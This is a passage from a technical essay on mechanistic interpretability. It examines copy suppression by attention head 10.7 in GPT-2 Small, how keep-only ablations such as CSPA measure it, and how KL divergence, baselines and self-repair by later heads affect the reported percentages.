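A token can satisfy the succession rule even if succession didn't cause the gain on that token. Suppose the correct next token is "4", and the head puts 25% of its attention on "Chapter" and 2% on "3", which is among its five most attended tokens. This satisfies the rule, but the head may have raised the logit of "4" mainly because its OV circuit turns "Chapter" into a mild preference for all digits. The whole gain would still count as succession.

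A researcher can check whether a gain came from succession, because a head's output is a sum of one term per earlier position. They can multiply the term for "3" by the output matrix and see how much of the rise in the logit of "4" comes from it, though the final normalisation step makes this split approximate. If that term supplies most of the rise, the gain can be counted as succession with much more confidence. The successor score alone isn't enough, since it shows that the OV circuit can turn "3" into "4" but not whether it did so at this token.

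Mean ablation can also create gains that belong to no behaviour. For example, a head's average output might slightly favour digits because the head often promotes them elsewhere, while its real output on a line of plain prose is close to zero. Replacing that output with the average shifts a little probability from the right word to digits, so the loss goes up and the token counts as one where the head helped. These tiny gains can add up. If 50,000 tokens gain 0.0002 each, they contribute 10 units, while 200 tokens where the head itself lowers the loss by 0.1 contribute 20. A third of the measured loss reduction would then come from the substituted average. Some of the 28.7% that fits no rule for head 12.0 may be of this kind, and finding more behaviours would not explain that part.

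Repeating the attribution with a different ablation would help separate such artefacts from real functions. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) also compared per-token losses with and without each head, but set the head's output to zero. It distinguishes a full ablation, which removes everything the head contributes, from a pattern-preserving ablation, which keeps the head's influence on where later heads attend but removes its influence on what they write. The choice of ablation can change how much of the loss reduction is attributed to each behaviour. For example, if a head helps later heads find the last number in a list and so continue it correctly, a full ablation counts that help as part of the head's effect, but a pattern-preserving or direct-effect ablation does not.

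### Finding the classes from the data

People identified all four behaviours by reading examples, so any function they didn't notice is counted as unclassified. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) derived the classes from the model instead. For each of 780,000 tokens in context, drawn from 13 parts of the Pile, they calculated the susceptibility of every attention head in Pythia-14M, a much smaller relative of Pythia-1.4B. This gave each token a list of numbers, one per head. They then linked tokens with similar lists and searched for groups with many links between their members and few to tokens outside.

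This produced 510 interpretable groups. Some were grammatical, such as words that open a sentence, and others belonged to code or mathematics. The groups often separated different uses of the same token, such as a full stop used as a decimal point and one that ends a statement, or an asterisk used for multiplication and one that marks emphasis. Half of the groups had a counterpart among the features that another method, the sparse autoencoder, had found in Pythia-70M. The groups also remained coherent when Gordon and colleagues measured them in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

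A researcher could add up a head's Δ within each of these groups, including the harmful tokens, and look for large positive or negative totals. For head 12.0, this might divide the unclassified 28.7% into smaller parts. The groups would not necessarily correspond to the head's functions, because they are made up of tokens to which all the heads respond in a similar way. One head may do several things within a group, or do the same thing in many groups. With 510 totals to inspect, a few will look large by chance, so any pattern needs checking on new text.

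## Keeping only the hypothesised mechanism

Loss attribution can lead researchers to credit a behaviour that did not produce the gain. A keep-only ablation reduces this risk by intervening on the head itself, but researchers must first translate the hypothesis into exact operations. McDougall and colleagues designed such a test for head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small and called it copy suppression-preserving ablation (CSPA).

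### How copy suppression works

The text "All's fair in love and" should continue with "war". If head 10.7 is removed, GPT-2 Small continues with "love" instead. With the head in place, copy suppression prevents this mistake in three steps:

1. **Prior copying.** Components in earlier layers predict that the next token will be "love", which is already in the text.
2. **Attention.** At "and", head 10.7 attends back to "love" because "love" is the current prediction.
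3. **Suppression.** The head's OV circuit writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

The attention step depends on what the model is about to predict as well as on the words in the text. If the earlier layers already strongly predicted "war", the head would probably attend little to "love".

McDougall and colleagues tested this dependence on the two-name sentences, where the name mover heads do the prior copying. They replaced the name movers' contribution to head 10.7's input with the contribution from a sentence with unrelated names. Head 10.7 then gave the correct name only 0.08 more attention than the other name. For head 11.10, the second copy-suppressing head in the model, the difference was 0.0006.

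*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* tested its hypothesis that such heads also suppress true statements, using prompts that state a fact and then require the model to repeat it. Multiplying the suppressing heads' attention to the stated answer by ten reduced correct answers to less than 70% in both GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B. Pythia-6.9B's wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also". The heads therefore suppress stated answers whether they are true or false, although a tenfold increase in attention is far outside their normal range.

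It is less clear why a model would learn a head that does this. One theory is that early heads copy words because a word that has appeared once is more likely to appear again, but they copy too much, and later heads learn to correct them. Another is that suppression limits overconfidence. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 turns GPT-2 Small from overconfident on balance to underconfident, but McDougall and colleagues point out that the head's influence on confidence could be a side effect.

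*Copying Before Suppression* provides some support for the first theory. Early in training, Pythia-160M usually favoured the repeated name in two-name sentences, choosing the correct name only 31.7% of the time. Copying heads were already writing the repeated name, but the head that later suppresses it gave less than 1% of its attention to the name's second mention. Transplanting the suppressing head's final weights into the early model recovered 35% to 68% of the eventual improvement in logit difference, depending on model size. This evidence comes only from name sentences, so it does not show that copying also develops before suppression on ordinary text.

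### Evidence from the weights

The last two steps imply properties of the head's weights that a researcher can check without running the model on any text. The checks use each token's unembedding vector, which is its entry in the output matrix W_U. The more of this vector the residual stream contains, the higher the token's logit.

McDougall and colleagues also need a vector for a token that appears in the text. They use the output of the model's first feed-forward layer, MLP0, when it receives only the token's embedding from the matrix W_E. Later components rely on this output more than on the embedding. Deleting the embedding after MLP0 has processed it lowered the average loss slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

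The OV check computes

M_OV = W_U W_OV MLP0(W_E)

This matrix has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. If we ignore layer normalisation, column i contains the change to every logit when the head attends only to token i. Its diagonal entry is the change to token i's own logit. If the head suppresses whatever token it attends to, the diagonal entries should be among the most negative in their columns.

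For 84.70% of tokens, the diagonal entry is one of the ten most negative in its column, and for 98.86% it is in the lowest 5%. Ten entries chosen at random from the column's roughly 50,000 would include it only 0.02% of the time. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of", "that" and "the", and there is little reason for a model to copy these just because they have appeared before.

The result is similar on real text, at 78.24% for the OpenWebText pairs with strong attention, even though positions in real text carry information about their context as well as their own token.

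The attention check uses a second matrix:

M_QK = W_U W_QK MLP0(W_E)

The entry in row i and column j is the attention score the head would give to token j in the text if the current position contained only the unembedding vector of token i. Using this vector alone is a simplified version of the model predicting i. Copy suppression requires the head to attend to the token being predicted, so each diagonal entry should be the largest in its row. This holds for 95.72% of tokens.

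A head that merely matched similar vectors might also have a strong diagonal, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to produce logits. Such a head would look for earlier copies of the current token, whatever the model was predicting. To rule out this simpler explanation, McDougall and colleagues put the MLP0 vector on both sides of W_QK, so that the query represented the current token instead of the predicted one. The diagonal entries then ranked much lower.

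For head 10.7, the median rank of the diagonal entry is 1 when the query is the prediction and about 79 out of 50,000 when it is the current token. A rank of 79 is still near the top, so the head has some tendency to match identical tokens, but a much stronger one to match the prediction. Head 3.0, a duplicate token head, has the opposite pattern, with a median rank of 2 for the current token and about 1,900 for the prediction. The median rank for name movers is no better than 561 with any combination of vectors.

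The 2023 version of the paper repeats the attention check on GPT-2 Medium. The two heads that stood out most were among the three that most strongly opposed the correct name in two-name sentences. The weights can therefore help find candidate heads in another model before anyone has examined those heads on ordinary text.

But both matrices describe an idealised head. To see how much the simplification matters, McDougall and colleagues took completions where head 10.7 was most useful and reduced the vector at each of the two most attended tokens to the part that represents the token alone. Attention to these tokens had averaged 0.21, and the median change was a fall of 0.09. With a better approximation, which let the earlier layers process the token with almost no access to its context, the median fall was 0.06. The head's attention therefore also depends on information the matrix leaves out.

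### The ablation step by step

CSPA applies the hypothesis to the head's behaviour on actual text. At each position i, it works as follows:

1. Run the intact model and record head 10.7's attention weights A(i, j) and result vectors r(j), which are what the head would write if it attended only to position j.
2. Apply the logit lens to the residual stream just before the head, to find how strongly the model already predicts each token in the text so far.
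3. Keep the result vectors from the 5% of source tokens that the model predicts most strongly. Replace all the others with an average result vector.
4. Project each remaining result vector onto the unembedding vector of its own source token. Delete the projection if it would raise that token's logit.
5. Add the vectors together using the original attention weights, then compare the resulting predictions with those of the intact model.

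Step 3 is the QK ablation and step 4 is the OV ablation. With 1,000 source tokens, the QK ablation keeps 50. In the "love and war" sentence, it keeps "love" because the model strongly predicts that word, and it replaces the result vectors of the other words.

If u is the source token's unembedding vector, the OV ablation replaces r with

r_keep = min(0, (r · u)/(u · u)) u

For example, suppose, in two dimensions, that "love" has the unembedding vector u = (3, 4) and that the head's result vector at "love" is r = (−2, −1). The dot product r · u is −10, so r lowers the logit of "love" by 10 when the head puts all its attention there. Since u · u = 25, the projection of r onto u is (−10/25) × (3, 4) = (−1.2, −1.6). The ablation keeps this projection, which also lowers the logit of "love" by 10. It deletes the remainder, (−0.8, 0.6), which is perpendicular to u and has no effect on that logit.

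The remainder can affect other words. If "loves" has the unembedding vector (4, 3), the original vector lowers its logit by 11, but the projected one lowers it by 9.6. The projection keeps all the suppression of "love" and part of the suppression of "loves". If the result vector had been (2, 1), it would have raised the logit of "love" by 10, and the ablation would have deleted the whole vector.

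Step 5 uses the original attention weights, so CSPA tests whether the head's effect comes from strongly predicted tokens, but not whether the hypothesis can predict how much attention each of those tokens receives.

### How much the ablation preserves

McDougall and colleagues ran both parts of the ablation separately and together on OpenWebText, measuring the damage as KL divergence.

| Ablation | Effect explained | Damage remaining |
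|---|---|---|
| QK only | 95.2% | 4.8% |
| OV only | 81.1% | 18.9% |
| Both (CSPA) | 76.9% | 23.1% |

Discarding the contributions of 95% of source tokens removes very little of the head's effect, so nearly all of the effect comes from tokens the model was already predicting relatively strongly. The OV ablation removes about four times as much, but it still preserves more than four-fifths of the effect while reducing each result vector to a single direction in GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional residual stream. The separate losses add up to 23.7%, close to the 23.1% lost when both ablations run together, so the two ablations seem to remove mostly different parts of the effect.

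CSPA preserves more of the head's effect where that effect is larger. McDougall and colleagues sorted completions into 100 equal groups by how much mean ablation changed the predictions. In the group with the largest changes, CSPA explained 88.1% of the effect. The overall figure is lower because CSPA preserves less in the other groups. If the top group accounted for a fifth of the total effect, for example, the other 99 would average about 74%. The unexplained part of the effect therefore does not come mainly from a few passages where the head has a large effect by doing something else.

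The way the researchers developed the ablation also affects how to read the result. In *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a blog post about the project, they say they tested a version on OpenWebText, looked for cases that resembled copy suppression but that the ablation missed, and revised it to include them. They repeated this until it captured everything that looked like copy suppression to them. This helped them refine the hypothesis and discover that the head suppresses related words, but it also means they shaped the test partly by looking at its failures. A percentage would be stronger evidence if it came from applying a version fixed in advance to unseen text than if it came from text used to revise the ablation.

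### Related word forms

The loss in the OV ablation has at least one likely cause: the head often suppresses a related word more than the source token itself. McDougall and colleagues wrote rules for when two tokens count as related, which cover differences in:

- capitalisation, as in "pier" and "Pier"
- a space at the start of the token
- singular and plural
- words with the same root, such as "drive", "driver" and "driving"
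- the way the tokeniser divides a word, as with "keley", the end of a divided "Berkeley", and the single token for " Berkeley"

By these rules, the most suppressed token was a related token in about 38% of the OpenWebText pairs with strong attention, and the source token itself in about 36%. McDougall and colleagues therefore suggest that "semantic copy suppression" describes the head better than suppression of exact copies.

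One passage has an instruction that begins "Wrap up the salmon fillets". After the word "carefully" later in the passage, the model wrongly predicts "wrapping". Head 10.7 attends to "Wrap" and suppresses "wrapping", which differs from "Wrap" in both capitalisation and ending.

Related words have similar unembedding vectors, so suppressing one partly suppresses the other, but this does not fully explain why the intact head suppresses some related tokens more than the source token. The average cosine similarity between the source and these related tokens was 0.52. If their unembedding vectors had the same length, a result vector projected onto the source would, on average, lower the related token's logit only 52% as much as the source's. The OV ablation therefore underestimates suppression of related words, which probably accounts for some of the 18.9% it loses.

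Attention may also suppress related forms in other settings. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that middle-layer attention outputs suppress tokens such as "Europeans", "european" and "europe" when a prompt negates "Europe". Suppression was less common than promoting an alternative. The study examined negation prompts, so it does not show that these layers contain copy-suppressing heads.

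### A stricter test of the trigger

The QK ablation reuses head 10.7's own attention weights, so its 95.2% doesn't show that researchers have a better understanding of when the head acts than of what it writes. If two tokens survive the 5% filter and the head gives one of them 40% of its attention and the other 1%, the ablation preserves that difference without explaining it.

McDougall and colleagues therefore designed a version that recalculates the attention scores. For each source token T, it computes the score using only the part of the query-side residual stream that lies along T's unembedding vector. If the head attends to a token because the model is predicting it, and the unembedding direction carries that prediction, the new scores should resemble the old ones. They did not change how the head computes its output from the attended tokens, so any damage had to come from the change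 in attention.

This version recovered only 25% of the effect. The corresponding operation on the output side, projecting each result vector onto one unembedding direction, preserved 81.1%. These two figures are more comparable than 81.1% and 95.2%, because both operations reduce a vector to the single direction named in the hypothesis. The unembedding direction therefore describes what the head writes much better than it describes what makes the head attend.

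Some of the difference may come from the softmax, which magnifies errors in attention scores. Suppose the head gives "love" 40% of its attention. If the recalculated score is too low by 2 and the other scores are correct, the attention falls to about 8%, which removes four-fifths of the suppression. An error of the same relative size in an output vector would usually do less harm. So although 25% means that the unembedding direction alone is a poor substitute for the real query, it does not mean that the researchers understand only a quarter of the trigger.

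According to *All's Fair in Love and Love*, the result overturned the researchers' long-held belief that the unembedding was the main input to the query. Their earlier experiments had all been consistent with this belief, and they discovered the mistake only when they intervened on the query directly.

The worst failures often involved proper nouns and similar words. The intact head attended most to a capitalised word nine times as often as the altered head did. McDougall and colleagues made two changes to correct this. They kept the part of the query in the space spanned by the unembedding vectors of T and its related tokens, rather than using T's vector alone. They also used text outside the test set to learn a scale and an offset for each vocabulary token's attention score.

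Together, these changes raised the recovered effect to 61%. The first extends the hypothesis in a way the output-side evidence already supported. The second is harder to interpret because it adds about 100,000 learned numbers, which can encode that the head attends more to some tokens than to others, but not why. The 61% combines both changes, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from recognising related words.

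McDougall and colleagues then looked at the worst remaining errors, the 57 of 6,000 cases in which the altered predictions differed from the original ones by a KL divergence of at least 0.1. In 39 of these, the intact head attended most to a capitalised word, a far higher share than capitalised words normally make up in English. They take this as a sign that the projection misses some predictions that the head suppresses, and that the head is not performing an entirely different task.

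This is plausible, since names often have several forms and the tokeniser may split them differently each time. But counting capital letters does not show that earlier layers were predicting the attended word, because a second function involving names could produce the same pattern. A direct check would be to apply the logit lens to each of the 57 cases and see whether the attended word, or a related form, was among the top predictions. The other 18 cases also need an explanation, and we can't learn much from the 57 about the smaller errors in the remaining 5,943.

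Two further experiments favour the idea that the missing information accompanies the prediction. In one, McDougall and colleagues took the completions where the head was most useful and kept only the part of the query perpendicular to the unembedding vector. If a separate mechanism made the head attend to some tokens, this part alone should often have maintained its attention where the unembedding direction alone did not. They rarely saw such cases.

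The other experiment used two-name sentences. Name movers 9.6 and 9.9 contributed most to the query that made head 10.7 attend more to the correct name. For both, the part of their output perpendicular to the name's unembedding vector mattered slightly more than the part along it. Adding more of head 9.9's output along the unembedding vector still increased head 10.7's attention to the name, so this direction is part of the trigger. Head 10.7 also uses something else that the name movers write, but its content is unknown. The researchers suggest looking for it with sparse autoencoders, which can find directions that do not correspond to any single token.

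### Keep-only tests in newer models

*All's Fair in Love and Love* reports that the researchers also looked for a head like 10.7 in larger models, but none was as clean when they projected its output onto unembedding vectors. Copy suppressors in those models may also use other directions. If so, the OV ablation would give them a low percentage even if they suppressed copied tokens. Later keep-only tests have tended to use different descriptions of what a head does.

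In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) describe attention patterns with short computer programs. They recorded the attention weights of every head in several models on simple stories, then had Claude Sonnet 4 write Python functions that predict the weights from the text. They scored each program by its overlap with the real pattern. To calculate this, they compared the predicted and real weights at each pair of positions, then divided the sum of the smaller weights by the sum of the larger ones. Finally, they replaced the heads' attention weights with the best programs' predictions and left the OV circuits unchanged.

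This is a stricter test of attention than the QK ablation in CSPA because the program has to supply every weight. Replacing the quarter of heads whose programs fitted best raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average across GPT-2, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3.2-3B. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a 16% rise means the loss increased by about 0.15.

Comparing the programs with head removal shows why closely matching a head's attention pattern isn't enough. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B, the programs did less damage than setting the same heads' outputs to zero. In TinyLlama, they did about as much damage as removal until roughly a quarter of the heads had been replaced. Hayes and colleagues think that most of the heads replaced early attend mainly to the first token and contribute little. If keeping only the program's pattern does as much damage as removing the heads, the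 effect explained is close to 0%, however closely the program matches the original pattern. Programs from the wrong category did far worse than removal, increasing perplexity by more than 1,000% within the first 5–10% of heads, so their effect explained would be strongly negative.

These programs would have difficulty with copy suppression because they receive only the text, while head 10.7's attention depends on what earlier layers predict. An accurate program would have to predict the next word much as the model does. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) avoids the restriction to text by writing rules in terms of sparse autoencoder features, which can represent the model's internal state. Simple rules linking a feature at one position to a feature at another approximated several GPT-2 Small heads well, especially in early layers. Head 10.7 is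 in one of the last layers, where the relevant state is probably harder to describe.

Other researchers look for a small part of a head that is sufficient, without naming its function in advance. They use singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of simple parts, each reading from one direction and writing to another. *Beyond Components* (2025) applied this to GPT-2 Small, where a head's QK matrix has 64 such parts. Keeping only a learned selection of parts changed the model's predictions much less than keeping only the largest parts or random ones.

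*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) applied a similar selection to heads that pick out list items that meet a condition. With only the selected QK parts, the heads scored 0.766 on a measure of their causal role in the task, and 0.752 on examples unlike those used to make the selection. The small drop suggests that the selection did not depend on the details of the original examples. Both studies used task prompts, so their results do not show how much of a head's effect on ordinary text the selected parts would preserve.

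In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to an entire four-layer, 67-million-parameter model trained on the Pile. They split its weight matrices into simple parts and trained a second network to choose the few parts needed on each input. The model had to give nearly the same output whichever of the other parts they deleted, fully or partly, including combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible.

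CSPA has no equivalent to this last requirement. It deletes everything outside the hypothesis at once, so two deleted parts with opposite effects can cancel. For example, if one part raises a token's logit by 2 and the other lowers it by 2, deleting both leaves the logit unchanged, and the explanation appears complete. Deleting only one would change the logit and show that the explanation is missing something.

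Bushnaq and colleagues also found that the parts of an attention layer usually span several heads. For example, the layer's tendency to attend to the previous token came from parts shared between heads. A keep-only test of one head would capture only a share of such a function, even if the hypothesis described all of it correctly.

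## What the percentage measures: metrics, baselines and other heads

The 76.9% for head 10.7 is a ratio, so it depends on how researchers measure damage and what they count as removing the head. McDougall and colleagues also scored the same keep-only ablation by its effect on loss, in two ways, with very different results:

| Measure of damage | Effect explained | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 76.9% | 23.1% |
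| Net change in loss | 82% | 18% |
| Absolute change in loss | 45% | 55% |

In the net figure, rises and falls in loss cancel out before the division, while the absolute figure counts both as damage. Suppose removing a head raises the loss by 0.60 on one token and lowers it by 0.40 on another, while the keep-only ablation raises it by 0.29 on the first and lowers it by 0.26 on the second. The effect explained is 85% using net damage (0.03 out of 0.20) but 45% using absolute damage (0.55 out of 1.00).

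A high net figure means that copy suppression provides most of the head's average benefit. The altered model may still treat individual tokens differently from the intact model, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the average. This cancellation can be large because head 10.7 harms almost as many completions as it helps. McDougall and colleagues think the absolute figure is low because the head is not very useful on many completions. In the percentile with the most extreme changes in loss, the ablation explains 73.3% of the absolute change.

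### Why KL divergence behaves like a variance

KL divergence is the expected rise in loss if the next token were drawn from the intact model's predicted distribution. In its definition, the term log(p(k)/q(k)) is the change in loss if token k comes next, and the weights p(k) are the intact model's probabilities. Real text doesn't follow those probabilities exactly, but the closer it comes, the closer KL divergence is to the net change in loss. This may be why the first two figures in the table are similar.

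For small changes, KL divergence also has a simple form. Let a(k) be the change in token k's logit. The new probabilities are

q(k) = p(k) e^a(k) / Σ_j p(j) e^a(j)

Putting this into the definition of KL divergence gives an exact expression:

KL = log(Σ_k p(k) e^a(k)) − Σ_k p(k) a(k)

Now let m be the average of a(k) and s the average of a(k)², both weighted by p(k). When the changes are small, e^a is approximately 1 + a + a²/2, so the sum inside the logarithm is about 1 + m + s/2. Its logarithm is about m + s/2 − m²/2. Subtracting m leaves

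KL ≈ (s − m²)/2 = ½ Var_p(a)

KL divergence is about half the variance of the logit change under the model's own distribution. Adding the same amount to every logit changes neither the variance nor the predictions. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* uses this approximation to score how much a connection affects the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) derive it from a Taylor expansion in *Conditional Co-Ablation*.

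The approximation becomes less accurate as the changes grow. When "Mary" falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and "John" rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the gap between their logits changes by 1.39. The approximation, half the variance, is then 0.15, while the exact divergence is 0.19.

### What 23.1% unexplained means

The effect explained is calculated from the logit changes caused by removing the head and those that remain under the keep-only ablation. If KL divergence is half the variance of the logit changes, the effect explained is one minus the remaining variance divided by the total variance, which is the same form as "variance explained" in statistics.

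Variance is measured in squared units, so the typical size of the remaining error is the square root of the unexplained share. For 23.1%, the square root is 0.48. The typical error is therefore about 48% as large as the head's full effect on the logits, where "typical" means the root mean square. The same conversion applies to the other KL results for head 10.7:

| Ablation | Effect explained | Error relative to full effect |
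|---|---|---|
| QK only | 95.2% | 22% |
| OV only | 81.1% | 43% |
| Both | 76.9% | 48% |
| Both, in the 1% of completions with the largest effect | 88.1% | 34% |
| Recalculated attention, adjusted | 61% | 62% |
| Recalculated attention, unadjusted | 25% | 87% |

Because the metric squares the error, a researcher with no hypothesis about what the head does could still score 75% with a cruder intervention. Suppose the researcher moves the head's direct contribution halfway towards its average, keeping half of its effect everywhere. The remaining error is half the full effect, so the effect explained is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75.

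The copy suppression result is still more informative than that, because the ablation discards the contributions of 95% of source tokens and keeps only one direction for each of the rest. But 76.9% doesn't mean that an average logit change keeps three-quarters of its size.

Some of the error may arise because the ablation keeps the right pattern but makes it too weak or too strong. A researcher could check by multiplying the retained output by a single number, chosen on separate text, and seeing whether the error falls substantially.

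### Why the absolute figure is lower

The change in loss at a single token is approximately m − a(t), where t is the token that comes next. This approximation is linear in the logit changes, so halving them all roughly halves the absolute change in loss, but it reduces the KL divergence to a quarter.

The 55% of absolute loss change left unexplained is therefore more comparable with the 48% error than with the 23.1%. Removing the squaring alone would reduce the effect explained from 76.9% to about 52%, only seven percentage points above the reported 45%.

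Three approximations could account for this difference. The variance formula assumes small changes, so it is least accurate where the head has its largest effects. The 48% is a ratio of root mean squares, while the 55% is a ratio of average absolute values. Root mean squares give more weight to large effects, and the ablation works best on those, so the 48% should be lower. KL divergence uses the model's probabilities, while loss uses the actual next tokens.

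The same reasoning helps explain why the head appears to help and harm almost equally often. If the next token were drawn from the model's predicted distribution, the main part of the loss change, m − a(t), would average exactly zero, leaving only the much smaller second-order part. With a KL divergence of 0.01, for example, the loss would rise by 0.01 on average, but changes at individual tokens would have a standard deviation of about 0.14. A useful head can therefore have large gains and harms that nearly cancel. The numbers of helpful and harmful completions need not be equal, but a near balance is not strong evidence that the head is malfunctioning.

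### Changes to improbable tokens

KL divergence barely registers a change to a token that the model considers very unlikely. If only one token's logit changes, by a, the approximate divergence is

½ p(1 − p)a²

Suppose removing a head raises one token's logit by 1. If the token starts with a probability of 30%, the exact KL divergence is about 0.12. If it starts at 0.001%, the divergence is about 0.000007. But if the token does come next in the second case, the loss falls by almost 1. The absolute loss measure counts this as a large change, even though the overall distribution has barely changed.

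McDougall and colleagues expect their ablation to miss such cases, because it keeps only the source tokens that the model already predicts relatively strongly. As evidence, they report that the ablation explains less when they measure loss, and that more completions have a small KL divergence and a sizeable loss change than the reverse.

Neither observation is strong evidence for this explanation. Only the absolute loss result is lower than the KL result, and most of that gap could arise because a small logit change affects loss roughly linearly but KL divergence roughly quadratically. This difference would also produce many completions with a small divergence and a larger loss change, even when the tokens involved are not improbable. For example, if two tokens each have a probability of 50% and the gap between their logits changes by 0.1, the loss changes by about 0.05 but the KL divergence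 is only 0.00125.

A more direct test would group completions by the probability the intact model gave the actual next token, then calculate the absolute effect explained in each group. If improbable tokens cause the shortfall, the score should drop sharply in the low-probability groups.

### The same ablation on other heads

McDougall and colleagues applied the ablation to every head in layers 9 to 11 to test whether the high score is specific to head 10.7. One version kept only projections that lower the source token's logit, and another also kept those that raise it.

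Head 10.7 had the highest score, but the QK and OV ablations also recovered more than 50% of the KL divergence for many other heads. A head can therefore score above 50% without being mainly a copy suppressor. Such a score also doesn't require keeping half of a head's effect on the logits, since keeping 30% of that effect everywhere would give a score of 51%.

Copying easily explains some high scores in the version that keeps both signs, because a head that copies words writes along the same unembedding directions as head 10.7 but raises the logits instead of lowering them. A high score for a copying head in that version shows that the projection captures copying as well as suppression. A high score would be harder to reconcile with copying in the version that deletes positive projections.

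The QK ablation may also be an easy test for heads that often attend to the first token. If what a head writes from that token is close to its average output, replacing it with that average changes little. The researcher can then discard 95% of source positions and still keep most of the head's effect.

One way to allow for a lenient test is to subtract a baseline score B and rescale:

adjusted score = (score − B)/(1 − B)

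If the score is rescaled so that the baseline becomes 0% and 100% stays at 100%, 76.9% becomes 54% with a baseline of 50%, or 42% with a baseline of 60%. These baselines are only illustrations, because the right one isn't just the average of the other heads' scores. Heads such as 11.10 also suppress copied tokens, so subtracting their scores would remove part of the effect being tested.

A better baseline would apply false hypotheses to head 10.7 itself. For the QK ablation, a researcher could keep random sets of source tokens that received about as much attention as the strongly predicted ones. For the OV ablation, they could project each result vector onto the unembedding vector of a different word from the same passage. The scores would show how much of the head's effect remains after an equally narrow ablation when the hypothesis is wrong. Keeping the 5% of tokens that contribute most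 to the head's output would give an approximate upper limit for the QK score.

Two papers from 2026 use this kind of matched comparison for other claims about heads. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* chose the five most important heads for a copying task on one set of data and measured their effect on another. It compared that effect with 1,000 random draws from each of two matched control groups, and the selected heads had a clearly larger effect than both (p = 0.001). Using separate data matters because the heads with the largest measured effects in a sample rank highest partly by chance.

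Gong and colleagues also controlled for the size of an intervention. To test whether removing the three name movers reveals their backups in particular, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall effect on the output. Removing these sets did not reveal the backups. A baseline for copy suppression would need similar matching, since a false hypothesis whose intervention deletes much more of the head will score badly for that reason alone.

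### Direct and indirect paths

The denominator of the 76.9% includes only head 10.7's direct effect. In separate tests, the loss increase was 0.0102 for the direct path and 0.0016 for the indirect paths. If these increases were additive, the direct path would account for 86% of the total, which supports concentrating on it.

The effects of heads 10.7 and 11.10 probably don't simply add up, because 11.10 responds to what 10.7 has already suppressed. If a researcher cuts only the link between the heads, 10.7 still lowers the logit of "love", but 11.10 no longer adjusts for this, so together they suppress the word too much.

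This helps explain why holding 11.10's input from 10.7 at its original value halved the loss increase from the indirect paths. Surprisingly, doing so had little effect on the KL divergence. The link therefore seems to have more influence on whether the predictions get better or worse than on how far they move.

If the researcher removes head 10.7 entirely, head 11.10 makes up for some of the lost suppression, so the total damage could be smaller than the damage from the direct path alone. Adding 0.0016 to 0.0102 doesn't give the head's total effect, and the 76.9% doesn't measure how much of that total effect is explained by copy suppression.

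The reported size of the direct effect is also inconsistent. It is above 0.05 for head 10.7 in a footnote about the control on other heads, which is at least about five times the 0.0102 from the path tests. This need not affect the percentage if both averages come from the same run, but it makes comparisons between the heads' absolute effects less certain.

### How later heads hide an effect

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Gong and colleagues measured it on the two-name sentences by removing all three name movers. The margin between the correct and incorrect names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, although the direct contributions of the heads changed much more:

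| Heads | Contribution before | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight known backup heads | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

The backups' contribution rose by 1.11, but the total from the other heads, including heads 10.7 and 11.10, rose slightly more, by 1.17. When the name movers stop predicting the correct name, these two heads suppress it less, which helps restore the prediction.

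McDougall and colleagues estimated how much of the repair heads 10.7 and 11.10 provide. They measured each later component's direct contribution to the logit difference before and after removing the name movers, then divided each component's change by the total change across all later components. The two heads accounted for 39% of the total.

Backup heads and copy-suppressing heads respond to name movers in opposite ways. When a name mover predicts a name, a backup head attends to that name less, while a copy-suppressing head attends to it more. When the name movers are removed, the backup head copies more and the copy-suppressing head suppresses less. The two types also seem to rely on different signals. Deleting the part of the name movers' output along the name's unembedding vector made little difference to most backup heads, so they must respond to something else in that output.

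Removing heads one at a time can miss backups. Gong and colleagues construct an example with two heads, either of which can be removed from the intact model with no effect. One is irrelevant, while the other can take over completely if an earlier head fails. The usual measurements on the intact model give identical results for both, but removing the earlier head first shows which is the backup.

Conditional co-ablation measures the effect of removing each candidate head, once in the intact model and once after removing the name movers, and ranks the heads by how much that effect grows. A randomly chosen known backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 60.3% for a ranking based only on the effect of removing each head from the intact model.

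To confirm that the known backups were responsible for the repair, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the backups at their original outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.57. Removing a head also changes how strongly the model rescales everything else, so they checked whether layer normalisation could explain the result. When they fixed the scale, the backups retained about 80% of their growth, and the ranking became more accurate.

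Self-repair can distort the percentage in either direction. Suppose removing a head would do damage of 0.010 without compensation, but later heads reduce this to 0.004. If a keep-only ablation does damage of 0.003 and triggers no compensation, the effect explained falls from 70% to 25%. If compensation instead hides most of the keep-only damage but little of the removal damage, the percentage will be too high. Measuring only the direct effect avoids both problems, but it leaves out anything the head does through later layers.

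### What replaces the head

The size of the denominator also depends on what the researcher replaces the head's output with. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which studies attention heads in reasoning models, describes a head's output as an average plus a variation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the variation. The versions of mean ablation tried in the paper often distinguished poorly between groups of heads, so the paper uses zero ablation and interprets large drops only as evidence that the model needs the head's complete output.

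The choice between zero and mean ablation can reverse a result. In *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*, the author trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and found a feature that responds to repeated words or phrases. Setting the output of head 3 in that layer to zero reduced the feature's activity by 57%, while replacing that output with its average increased the activity by 7%.

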